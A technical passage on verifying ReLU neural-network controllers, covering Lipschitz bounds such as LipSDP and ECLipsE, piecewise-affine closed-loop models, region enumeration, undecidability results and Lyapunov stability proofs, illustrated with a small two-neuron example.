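If an activation's slope stays between α and β, a change Δzᵢ in the input to neuron i and the resulting change Δaᵢ in its output satisfy (Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0. The values α = 0 and β = 1 work for both tanh and the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so β can be lowered to 1/4 for the sigmoid.

To prove that L ≤ √ρ, one has to show ‖Δu‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² ≤ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires the stronger inequality

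‖Δu‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + Σ 2λᵢΔaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≤ 0 for all Δx and Δa

For real pairs of inputs the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves the claim. With T as the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, Δz = W₁Δx and Δu = W₂Δa, the condition becomes a matrix inequality:

```
[ −ρI     W₁ᵀT         ]
[ TW₁     −2T + W₂ᵀW₂  ]   ⪯ 0
```

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and T, so a solver can find the smallest ρ. Deeper networks give a larger matrix of the same kind.

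For the small network, set both multipliers to 1. The expression then depends on the neurons only through the sum s = Δa₁ + Δa₂, and equals −ρΔx² + 1.6Δx·s − s². A two-by-two matrix in Δx and s is therefore enough:

```
[ −ρ     0.8 ]
[ 0.8    −1  ]   ⪯ 0
```

The matrix's diagonal entries are negative, so the condition holds exactly when the determinant ρ − 0.64 is at least zero. The smallest ρ that satisfies it is 0.64, which gives the bound L ≤ 0.8, equal to the true Lipschitz constant.

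### What LipSDP can miss

The biases do not appear in the matrix inequality, so the bound must hold for every choice of biases. If we change the second neuron's bias from −1 to 1, the two neurons become identical and cancel, and u = 1 for every x. The true Lipschitz constant is then 0, but LipSDP still returns 0.8. Kuang and colleagues prove that this gap can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer, and argue that it compounds with depth.

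Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with an extra multiplier for each pair of neurons, which they presented as the most accurate, but it is unsound. For this reason, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses only diagonal multipliers. It credits the counterexamples to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020).

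The small network is a counterexample. The pair constraint assumes that Δa₁ − Δa₂ lies between 0 and Δz₁ − Δz₂. When x moves from 0 to 1, both z₁ and z₂ rise by 0.8, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0. But a₁ rises by 0.8 and a₂ stays at zero, so Δa₁ − Δa₂ = 0.8. With a pair multiplier of 1/2 and the other multipliers at zero, the matrix inequality holds for every positive ρ, which would wrongly imply that u is constant.

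The diagonal version is sound, but the evidence that it is tight on trained networks is weaker than it appears. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues judged the true constants to be close to ‖W₆⋯W₁‖, the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound. For a ReLU network this is a valid lower bound if some input activates every neuron at once, but such an input may not exist. Kuang and colleagues give an example in which y = ReLU(1000x) feeds into z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the weights has magnitude one million, but z is zero for every x.

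### Run times and faster variants

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on a nine-core processor, once with a multiplier for each neuron and once with a single multiplier for each layer, which is faster but less accurate:

| Network | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

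With six times as many neurons in one layer, the computation took about 140 times as long. Bounding the network with 50,000 neurons was feasible only by splitting it into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

Later work tries to avoid solving one large SDP. Since each layer interacts only with its neighbours, most entries of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the constraint into smaller ones and obtains exactly the same bound. The exact penalty method instead replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty on the matrix's eigenvalues in the objective, so that ordinary gradient-based software can handle the problem. As ul Abdeen and colleagues point out, each step still needs an eigenvalue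 computation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, work through the network one layer at a time. In the notation of Syed and Hu, with ℓ hidden layers and a positive diagonal matrix Λₖ of multipliers for each, the calculation is

M₁ = I

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ

L ≤ √‖Wₗ₊₁Mₗ₊₁⁻¹Wₗ₊₁ᵀ‖, with l = ℓ

Any multipliers that keep every Mₖ positive definite give a sound bound. Splitting the large inequality in this way loses nothing. The loss comes from fixing each layer's multipliers before reaching the later layers. There are two ways to choose them:

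- ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer, which takes the weights of the next layer into account.
- ECLipsE-Fast uses the formula Λₖ = I/‖WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖ and needs no SDP at all.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, with bounds close to those of earlier methods and sometimes better.

Syed and Hu noticed that the formula in ECLipsE-Fast remains valid when multiplied by any number c between 0 and 2. For the small network, the bound is √(1.28/c), so the original choice c = 1 gives 1.13 and c = 1.99 gives 0.802. They also derived formulas that replace the matrix norm with sums over rows, or that first subtract part of the diagonal. Since nobody knows in advance which formula will be best, they recommend computing all of them, trying several values of c, and keeping the smallest bound.

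On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best of the new bounds was 3 to 8 percent below the ECLipsE-Fast bound. With 100 neurons per layer, it was 17.32, compared with 18.79 for ECLipsE-Fast. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the row-sum formula reduced the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 and ran faster. Setting c = 1.3 gave tighter bounds on the MNIST networks but looser ones on the deep random networks. These experiments compare upper bounds only with each other, so they do not show how far any of them is from the true Lipschitz constant.

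### Exact constants and local bounds

The Jacobian J of a ReLU network depends on the input x only through which neurons are active. The exact Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ‖J‖ over all patterns of active neurons that some input produces. A mixed-integer linear program can encode these patterns with the same 0/1 variables that encode the network's output. Branch and bound can instead split on neurons whose state is not yet fixed and discard every branch whose upper bound on ‖J‖ is below a value already found. Both methods take exponential time in the worst case.

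In the small network z₁ is always greater than z₂, so the second neuron is never active alone. The remaining three patterns have slopes 0, −0.8 and 0. After the change of bias, the neurons are either both active or both inactive, and an exact method finds that the slope is always 0. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Original network | Second bias changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1.6 | 1.6 |
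| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| LipSDP, diagonal multipliers | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exact | 0.8 | 0 |

A local bound uses the biases without enumerating activation patterns. Interval propagation over the chosen box shows which neurons are decided there and therefore have fixed slopes. For x between 0 and 2, only the second neuron is undecided, so the slope of u lies between −0.8 and 0. On a large box, most neurons are undecided and the advantage disappears.

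### Networks built to satisfy a bound

A designer can choose the Lipschitz constant before training instead of measuring it afterward. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases distances, so the whole network is also 1-Lipschitz. Scaling the output by L then gives a network with constant at most L.

Limiting the norm product excludes some useful controllers. The slope of the small network changes by 0.8 at x = −1.25 and again at x = 1.25. Any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes the same function must produce both changes, so its norm product is at least 1.6, however many neurons it has. A limit of 0.8 therefore excludes this controller, even though its true Lipschitz constant is 0.8.

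Several layer designs avoid some of this loss by using the slope restriction. A convex potential layer, for instance, computes

h − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Because the slopes of ReLU lie between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of this layer's Jacobian lie between −1 and 1 for any W and b. Ordinary training can therefore adjust the weights freely. The Sandwich layer is parameterized so that any parameter values satisfy the LipSDP inequality. Pauli and colleagues instead added that inequality to the training problem as a constraint, an approach that ul Abdeen and colleagues say scales poorly beyond small networks.

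Kuang and colleagues return to the norm product, but they replace ReLU with pairs of cosines and sines, which absorb the biases into the weights, and penalise the norm product during training. They compared this design with four established ones and with a ReLU network trained under the same penalty, at ten Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100. Test accuracy on MNIST was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound.

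Tightening the bound affects the fit more than the small difference in accuracy suggests. When the bound fell from 100 to 10, the training loss of the Sandwich network rose from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. MNIST is so easy that this hardly affects the labels, but the effect of a tight bound is clearer in a regression task from the same study, in which networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had to compress and reconstruct digits. The established designs were at best about as good as principal component analysis, a linear method, while the cosine and sine network had 12 to 24 percent less error than principal component analysis. A controller also has to output accurate numbers and not just a correct label, so the reconstruction task is probably the better guide to how much a tight bound would reduce a controller's accuracy, although the experiments didn't include a control task.

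### Is a global bound informative?

Researchers disagree about how useful a global Lipschitz constant is. Fazlyab and colleagues value it because one computation certifies every input, tested or not, and they obtained useful radii for robustly trained MNIST classifiers. Critics object that the radii are often too small to matter. The radii can be small because the bound is loose or because the network is steep somewhere, and better algorithms can only tighten the bound.

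Suppose the small network had a flaw near x = 5, where u rose by 0.5 over a width of 0.01. Its true global constant would be about 50, and the certified radius for τ = 0.2 would shrink from 0.25 to 0.004 at every state. But the network would be unchanged near x = 1, and its local constant on the interval from −2 to 2 would still be 0.8. For a fixed network like this one, the critics are right that even the exact global constant describes most states poorly.

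The norm-product bound is easier to defend for networks trained with it in mind. Penalising the norm product during training favours weights for which it is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a steep region anywhere in the input space raises the penalty. Kuang and colleagues therefore describe the constant as something the designer chooses, which fits their results on small image tasks.

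For a controller, the choice between a local and a global constant depends partly on where the state can go. A local constant on the interval from −2 to 2 applies only while the measured state stays in that interval, so using it at every time step requires a proof that the closed loop keeps it there. A global constant needs no such proof, so it can serve as a starting point when no invariant set is known yet.

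## Piecewise-affine systems and ReLU networks

A ReLU network follows an affine formula in each part of the state space. Output bounds and Lipschitz constants discard these formulas, reducing the network to an interval or a single number. Keeping the formulas in a proof makes it possible to treat the plant and network together as one piecewise-affine system.

A piecewise-affine (PWA) system divides the space of states and inputs into finitely many polyhedra, sets that a finite list of linear inequalities describes, and has one affine update rule on each. Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2025), in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems*, use the form

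x⁺ = Aᵢx + Bᵢu + pᵢ + w if (x, u) ∈ Pᵢ, for i = 1, …, s

The polyhedra P₁ to Pₛ cover all permitted states and inputs and overlap only along their borders. Each region can have its own set of possible disturbances. This is useful when the affine rules approximate a nonlinear plant and the disturbance w stands for the approximation error, which may vary in size between regions.

The system is continuous if neighbouring rules agree on their shared border. Otherwise, the definition must also specify which rule applies there, and a tiny change in the state can make the next state jump.

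### From activation patterns to regions

A network's activation pattern lists which neurons are active and which are inactive. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, derive both the region and the formula from this pattern. With the pattern fixed, each ReLU either returns its input z unchanged or returns zero, so layer by layer, the outputs remain affine in x. The pattern applies wherever z ≥ 0 for every active neuron and z ≤ 0 for every inactive one. These conditions give one linear inequality in x per neuron, so the region is a polyhedron. On a border between regions, some z equals zero, and ReLU(z) is then zero whether the neuron counts as active or not. Neighbouring formulas therefore agree on their shared border, and the network is a continuous PWA function.

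Now let such a controller compute u = Kⱼx + kⱼ on its region Rⱼ. Substituting this into the plant gives

x⁺ = (Aᵢ + BᵢKⱼ)x + Bᵢkⱼ + pᵢ + w if x ∈ Rⱼ and (x, Kⱼx + kⱼ) ∈ Pᵢ

Both conditions are linear in x, so the closed loop is also a PWA system. If the controller has r regions, the closed loop has at most s · r regions, and many of the combinations are usually empty.

The small plant has a single rule, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, so the loop has the same three regions as the network:

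| State | u | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1.25 | 1 | 1.2x + 1 + w |
| −1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 | −0.8x | 0.4x + w |
| x ≥ 1.25 | −1 | 1.2x − 1 + w |

The next state is 0.4x + w when |x| ≤ 1.25 and 1.2x − sign(x) + w when |x| > 1.25. At x = 1.25 both formulas give 0.5 + w. At each step in the outer regions, the plant increases |x| by 0.2|x| and the controller reduces it by 1, so without disturbance a state at 5 or −5 stays there.

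### Switched systems and hybrid automata

A switched system also has a finite list of update rules, but an outside signal selects the rule at each step. A stability proof for it usually has to cover every possible signal. In a PWA system the state selects the rule, which can determine whether the system is stable. The small loop uses 1.2x + 1 only for x ≤ −1.25, where adding 1 pushes the state towards zero. If an outside signal applied the same rule at every step from x = 1, the next states would be 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. A stability proof for all switching signals would also cover the PWA system, but no such proof exists for this loop.

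A hybrid automaton has a discrete mode that its continuous variables alone may not determine. For example, if a thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, the heater may be on or off at 20 degrees, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Within each mode, differential equations describe the continuous motion, and a change of mode may reset some of the variables. A deterministic, discrete-time automaton with affine rules becomes a PWA system when the mode is an extra state variable.

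### The mixed logical dynamical form

Optimisation solvers cannot handle if-then conditions directly. In *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints*, Bemporad and Morari (1999) proposed a form that solvers can use, the mixed logical dynamical (MLD) system, which consists of linear update equations and linear inequalities in real and integer variables. MLD systems can also represent logic rules and finite state machines. In *Equivalence of Hybrid Dynamical Models*, Heemels, De Schutter and Bemporad proved that MLD systems, PWA systems and three other classes are equivalent, though some of these equivalences hold only if certain variables are bounded.

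To convert a PWA system, Teichrib and Schulze Darup give each region a variable γᵢ that is 0 or 1 and a candidate next state vᵢ. With Hᵢ(x, u) ≤ hᵢ as the inequalities of region Pᵢ and M as a large constant, the constraints are

γ₁ + … + γₛ = 1

Hᵢ(x, u) ≤ hᵢ + M(1 − γᵢ)

−M(1 − γᵢ) ≤ Aᵢx + Bᵢu + pᵢ + w − vᵢ ≤ M(1 − γᵢ)

−Mγᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ Mγᵢ

x⁺ = v₁ + … + vₛ

For the region with γᵢ = 1, the terms with 1 − γᵢ vanish, so (x, u) must lie in Pᵢ and vᵢ must equal the affine rule. For every other region, the last inequality forces vᵢ = 0, and M is large enough that the remaining inequalities exclude nothing. This big-M method needs bounded states and inputs, since otherwise no M is large enough.

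Any sufficiently large M gives a correct encoding, but a needlessly large one loosens the solver's initial relaxation, just as loose neuron bounds do in the ReLU encoding. In the small loop with w = 0 and x between 0 and 2, only two rules apply and the smallest valid M is 1.4. The relaxed upper bound on x⁺ equals M here, so M = 1.4 gives the true maximum, while M = 10 gives a bound of 10.

Adding the 0/1 encoding of each ReLU turns one step of the closed loop into a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The MILP can be written without first listing the closed loop's regions, and its number of binary variables grows with the number of plant regions plus the number of neurons.

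### Model predictive control gives the same kind of law

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model at each time step to find the sequence of inputs over the next few steps that minimises a cost function and respects the constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again and repeats the calculation.

Bemporad, Heemels and De Schutter (2002), in *On Hybrid Systems and Closed-Loop MPC Systems*, proved that a linear or hybrid plant under MPC belongs to the same five classes if the controller uses a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost. As with ReLU networks, the reason is that the controller is piecewise affine. The same constraints hold with equality at the optimum throughout a polyhedron of states. With those constraints fixed, the optimality conditions are linear equations, so the best input is an affine function of x.

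The small controller is itself an example. Suppose MPC looks one step ahead, ignores w, and minimises

(1.2x + u)² + 0.5u² subject to |u| ≤ 1

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.4x + 3u = 0, so u = −0.8x. When that value exceeds the limit, the best choice is the limit. The two-neuron network computes exactly this function. With longer horizons and more state variables, solving the optimisation within one sampling period can become too slow, so engineers train networks to imitate MPC.

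### How the number of regions grows

N neurons have 2ᴺ activation patterns, but most of them usually belong to no input at all. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along one hyperplane, and N hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. The small network reaches this limit with 1 + 2 = 3 regions. For 300 neurons and five inputs the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Doubling a large number of neurons multiplies the limit by about 2ⁿ, so width is much more expensive when there are many inputs.

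The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The two-neuron layer 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further copy folds the interval again and doubles the number of regions. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 regions, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

Trained networks rarely have so many regions. Vincent and Schwager cite an empirical estimate of about Nⁿ regions for a network with N neurons and n inputs, but even that can be too high. For a learned model with two inputs and 40 neurons, the estimate is 1,600, but they counted 248. They also note that no known method predicts the number accurately without listing the regions.

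Following a loop for T time steps has the same effect as adding depth, because it chains T copies of the loop in a row. Ten steps of that learned model have 33,946 regions. The number of regions grows far more slowly for the small loop. Its update rule is strictly increasing when w = 0, so each step adds only two new borders, and ten steps have 21 regions.

### Listing the regions one by one

Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) is Vincent and Schwager's method for finding every region of a ReLU network. It moves from each region to its neighbours:

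1. Evaluate the network at one input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequality that each neuron contributes, and remove duplicates and inequalities that the others already imply. In the worst case this takes one linear program per neuron.
3. Each remaining inequality is a face of the region. Work out the activation pattern on the other side of that face.
4. Repeat for every new pattern until none is left.

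Crossing a face can switch several neurons at once, because a neuron in a later layer may switch at the same place as one in an earlier layer. Vincent and Schwager proved that a neuron can switch only if its own inequality coincides with the face or its input is identically zero. Their procedure therefore recomputes those neurons layer by layer.

For the small network, the search starts at x = 0, where only the first neuron is active. This region has faces at x = −1.25 and x = 1.25. Beyond 1.25 both neurons are active, which requires x ≥ −1.25 and x ≥ 1.25. The first inequality is redundant, so the only face leads back to the starting region. Likewise, the region below −1.25 has only one face, which also leads back. The search ends with three regions and never tries the impossible pattern in which only the second neuron is active.

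Vincent and Schwager's largest reported example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They chained three networks: one that predicts the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, the controller, and a learned model of the motion. The resulting system has only two state variables but 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours, about 1.7 seconds per region.

If a loop's update rule is a homeomorphism (continuous with a continuous inverse), the states that lead into a connected set also form a connected set, so a backward search can stop as soon as it has surrounded them. A sufficient condition is that the determinants of the upper-left square blocks of every region's matrix are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions for each block size. The small loop meets this condition because its slopes, 0.4 and 1.2, are both positive. For the ten-step version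 of the 40-neuron model, stopping early cut the search from 33,946 regions to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find that the taxiing loop's update rule is also a homeomorphism, although nobody had trained it to be one.

RPM can also stop at the first region that violates a claim. Exact methods that work layer by layer, such as the face lattice method in the comparison below, have to finish the last layer before they have any result. For one safety property on four ACAS Xu networks, Vincent and Schwager measured these times in seconds:

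| Property | RPM | Face lattice (layer by layer) | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 |
| violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 |
| holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 |
| holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 |

RPM found violations much faster than the layer-by-layer method, but took about twice as long when the property was true. For claims about outputs alone, a branch-and-bound verifier is usually the better choice, because it can discard a large part of the input set without listing the regions inside it. Listing every region is worthwhile for closed-loop analyses that need each region's matrix.

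### Networks that are easy to verify

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows polynomially in the number of neurons. The weights determine the hyperplanes, known algorithms list the regions between them in polynomial time, and each region needs only one linear program per output constraint. This is compatible with the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues, because their construction uses one network input for each variable of a Boolean formula, so the number of inputs is not fixed.

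They proved the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of affine functions. The small controller has this form:

u = max(−1, min(1, −0.8x))

The order of the affine functions' values determines which function gives the output, and that order changes only where two of the functions are equal. Here −0.8x equals 1 at x = −1.25 and −1 at x = 1.25. In general, pairs of m affine functions are equal on at most m(m − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and the network is affine on every region between them.

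Any continuous PWA function can take this form, but the conversion may make the network much larger. The ten folding layers above use 20 neurons to compute a function with 1,024 pieces, each with a different formula, so a lattice version needs 1,024 affine functions. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge that their result relates verification time to the size of the network, not to the complexity of the function it computes. With a linear plant, the same linear programs can check whether a polyhedron of states is invariant. In their experiments with random plants and controllers, none of the polyhedra was invariant and the check usually stopped early at a counterexample, so the measured times are a poor guide to how long a successful proof would take.

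### What no algorithm can decide

Stability is harder to decide than any claim about one step, even with very few regions. *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1997) proves that deciding whether all trajectories converge to zero is NP-hard for systems with one matrix on each side of a single hyperplane. The same holds for recurrent networks with just one sigmoid neuron.

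In one of their examples, the state contains two auxiliary numbers v and y, with v = 1 at the start. Each step halves v and moves y by half of the old v, down if y ≥ 0 and up if y < 0. Every sequence of signs for y arises from some starting value between −1 and 1. If the sign of y also selects which of two matrices multiplies the rest of the state, the system can apply the matrices in any order. A PWA system with two regions can therefore be as hard to analyse as a switched system with arbitrary switching. Blondel and Tsitsiklis later proved, in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, that no algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether all such products stay bounded.

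With more regions, a PWA system can simulate a computer. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez et al., 2000) encodes a two-counter machine in two state variables. A counter value k corresponds to the interval from 1 − 2⁻ᵏ to 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Adding 1 to the counter halves the distance to 1, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is zero exactly when the variable is below 1/2. These operations are affine on each region. The system goes to zero from every initial state exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

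That construction has jumps at the borders, which ReLU networks cannot produce. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, closed this loophole for systems x⁺ = σ(Ax), where σ limits each component to the range from −1 to 1. Since σ(z) = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1), a network with one hidden layer can compute this rule, so the result applies to ReLU controllers even on the trivial plant x⁺ = u. For PWA systems in general, Blondel and colleagues summarise the situation by the number of state variables:

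| System | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | decidable | left open | undecidable |
| Jumps allowed | left open | undecidable | undecidable |

These theorems rule out a program that gives the right answer for every system in finite time. They do not prevent a sound program from proving that many particular systems are stable. They also do not affect claims over a fixed number of steps, or the check that a given polyhedron is invariant, because both reduce to finitely many linear programs.

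For saturated linear systems, one procedure eventually proves stability whenever the system is stable. It checks that all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, then computes the image of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step, two steps and so on. Once the image lies strictly inside the cube, no component reaches its limit again, so the system is linear from then on and converges. If the system is unstable, the procedure may run forever. Searching for cycles at the same time does not guarantee that it stops, since some unstable systems have no periodic trajectory except the fixed point at zero. When A is symmetric, the eigenvalue check alone determines whether the system is stable.

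With one state variable and a continuous rule f, all trajectories converge to zero exactly when f(x) < x and f(f(x)) < x for every x > 0, with both inequalities reversed for x < 0. The small loop without disturbance fails this test on the whole line, because f(5) = 5. But the test also works on a closed interval that f maps into itself, and the loop passes it on every interval from −c to c with c < 5. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −5 and 5 therefore converges to zero.

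## Stability proofs for piecewise-affine dynamics

For a continuous loop with one state variable, comparing f(x) and f(f(x)) with x shows whether every trajectory converges. No test as simple exists for loops with more variables, and checking their regions one at a time can give the wrong answer.

### Two matrices and two outcomes

Take a state (a, b) and two linear rules:

A₁: (a, b) → (2b, 0)

A₂: (a, b) → (0, 2a)

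Suppose A₁ maps the state (a, b) to (2b, 0) and A₂ maps it to (0, 2a). Each is stable alone, because applying it twice gives (0, 0). If A₁ applies where |b| > |a| and A₂ applies elsewhere, each step doubles the larger component and discards the smaller one. Starting from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), and it keeps doubling. If the two regions are exchanged, each step doubles the smaller component and discards the larger one, so every trajectory reaches the origin within two steps.

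Both systems use the same two matrices, so a proof that ignores where each matrix applies cannot tell them apart. A single quadratic function V = pa² + 2qab + sb² fails even for the stable system with the regions taken into account. V has to decrease at every state, including these four:

- At (1, 1) and (1, −1), the next states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). This requires 4p < p + 2q + s and 4p < p − 2q + s, and adding the two gives 3p < s.
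- At (0.9, 1) and (−0.9, 1), the next states are (0, 1.8) and (0, −1.8). In the same way, this requires 2.24s < 0.81p.

So s would have to be more than 3p and less than 0.37p. That is impossible, because p = V(1, 0) must be positive.

A function with a different formula in each region does work:

V = 4 · min(a², b²) + max(a², b²)

Where |a| ≥ |b|, V = a² + 4b². The next state is (2b, 0), where V = 4b², so V falls by a². Where |a| < |b|, V = 4a² + b² and its next value is 4a², so V falls by b². In both regions, V is at least 5 · min(a², b²) and its next value is 4 · min(a², b²), so V falls by at least a fifth at each step.

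### The S-procedure

To automate such proofs, write the closed loop as x⁺ = Aᵢx + cᵢ where Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ, for regions i = 1, …, r. The decrease of V has to hold only inside each region, but a semidefinite program works with inequalities that hold for every x. The S-procedure bridges this gap. To prove that f(x) ≤ 0 wherever g₁(x), …, gₘ(x) are all non-negative, it looks for multipliers λₖ ≥ 0 such that

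f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x) ≤ 0 for every x

Inside the region the added terms are non-negative, so f(x) itself cannot be positive there. For a polyhedron, each entry of hᵢ − Hᵢx is non-negative inside the region, and so is the product of any two entries. These products are quadratic, so they fit into a matrix inequality. LipSDP uses the same idea with constraints on neurons.

In the stable two-matrix system, the cone a ≥ |b| satisfies a − b ≥ 0 and a + b ≥ 0, whose product is a² − b². V changes by −a² in this cone. To show that it falls by at least ½(a² + b²), use the multiplier ½:

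−a² + ½(a² + b²) + ½(a² − b²) = 0

Without the last term, the left-hand side would be positive at a = 0, b = 1, a point outside the cone.

The small loop also needs the S-procedure. For x between 1.25 and 4, the rule is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which is unstable on its own. With V = x², the change in V is 0.44x² − 2.4x + 1, which is positive for x > 5. Adding ½(x − 1.25)(4 − x) gives −0.06x² + 0.225x − 1.5, which is negative for every x.

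Biswas, Grieder and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey on Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, state the general conditions. Let Eᵢ = [−Hᵢ  hᵢ], so that Eᵢ times the vector (x, 1) is non-negative in region i. A common quadratic function V = xᵀQx, with the same Q in all regions, needs one inequality per region:

```
[ AᵢᵀQAᵢ − Q + ρI    AᵢᵀQcᵢ ]
[ cᵢᵀQAᵢ             cᵢᵀQcᵢ ]  +  EᵢᵀNᵢEᵢ  ⪯  0
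```

The unknowns are a positive definite Q, a positive number ρ, and for each region a symmetric matrix Nᵢ of non-negative multipliers.

### A quadratic function for each region

Some stable systems have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, so researchers turned to piecewise quadratic ones. *Computation of piecewise quadratic Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Johansson and Rantzer, 1998) expressed the search for such a function as a convex problem with matrix inequalities. *Quadratic Stabilization and Control of Piecewise-Linear Systems* (Hassibi and Boyd, 1998) used similar inequalities to design controllers as well as to analyse them.

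The 1998 method of Johansson and Rantzer was for continuous time, where a trajectory moves from a region into an adjacent one. In discrete time the state can jump from region i to any region j, and the change in V depends on both. Let V(x) = (x, 1)ᵀQᵢ(x, 1) in region i, and let

```
Āᵢ = [ Aᵢ  cᵢ ]        J = [ I  0 ]
     [ 0   1  ]            [ 0  0 ]
```

Biswas and colleagues then require

Qᵢ − EᵢᵀNᵢEᵢ ⪰ εJ for every region i

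ĀᵢᵀQⱼĀᵢ − Qᵢ + EᵢⱼᵀNᵢⱼEᵢⱼ ⪯ −ρJ for every possible transition from i to j

Here ε and ρ are positive, and Eᵢⱼ describes the part of region i whose next state lies in region j. The upper line makes V positive and the lower line makes it decrease. In regions that contain the origin, V has no linear or constant term.

There are r inequalities of the first kind and up to r² of the second. The learned model, with 248 regions, has up to 61,504 pairs, and the taxiing aircraft, with 93,298 regions, has up to 8.7 billion. Most pairs never occur, but identifying the ones that do can take one linear program per pair. Biswas and colleagues recommend first drawing a box around each region and another around its image after one step. If the box around one region's image does not overlap the box around another region, the transition between them is impossible and needs no linear program.

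The S-procedure with several constraints is only a sufficient condition, so the program can miss a piecewise quadratic Lyapunov function that exists. Using higher-degree polynomials for V and the multipliers reduces this conservatism. The solver must then write each expression as a sum of squares, which takes a matrix with C(n + d, d) rows for polynomials of degree 2d in n variables. Biswas and colleagues warn that the growth of this matrix limits the usable degree for systems with several hundred regions. Johansson's thesis instead proposes an automated procedure, based on linear programming duality, that makes the candidate function more flexible.

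### Affine functions checked at vertices

Piecewise-affine functions avoid the S-procedure. If an affine function is at most zero at every vertex of a bounded polyhedron, it is at most zero everywhere inside. With V(x) = Lᵢᵀx + Cᵢ in region i, it is therefore enough to check

V(x) ≥ α‖x‖₁ at the vertices of every region

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ρ‖x‖₁ at the vertices of every transition set

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components, and α and ρ are positive. The norm is convex, which keeps the argument valid when it appears in the inequalities. The search is a linear program with (n + 1)r unknowns for n state variables. It still needs the transition map, and listing the vertices can take a long time.

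This linear program loses nothing for a given set of regions: if a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function exists on them, the solver finds it. The choice of regions can still rule one out. The middle region of the small loop has zero in its interior, and a single affine piece with V(0) = 0 cannot be positive on both sides. After a cut at zero, V = |x| works. For the range from −4 to 4, the vertices on the positive side are these:

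| State | Next state | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1.875 | 1.25 | −0.625 |
| 4 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The state 1.875 appears because its next state lies on the border between two regions. V falls by at least 0.05|x| at each vertex, and therefore at every state in between. By symmetry, the same holds for negative states.

The same proof works on |x| ≤ m for any m between 1.25 and 5, since the change at x = m is 0.2m − 1, which is negative. The state cannot leave this set because it is a level set of V. This Lyapunov proof confirms that the undisturbed loop converges to zero from every state with |x| < 5. No other state converges, so this interval is the whole region of attraction.

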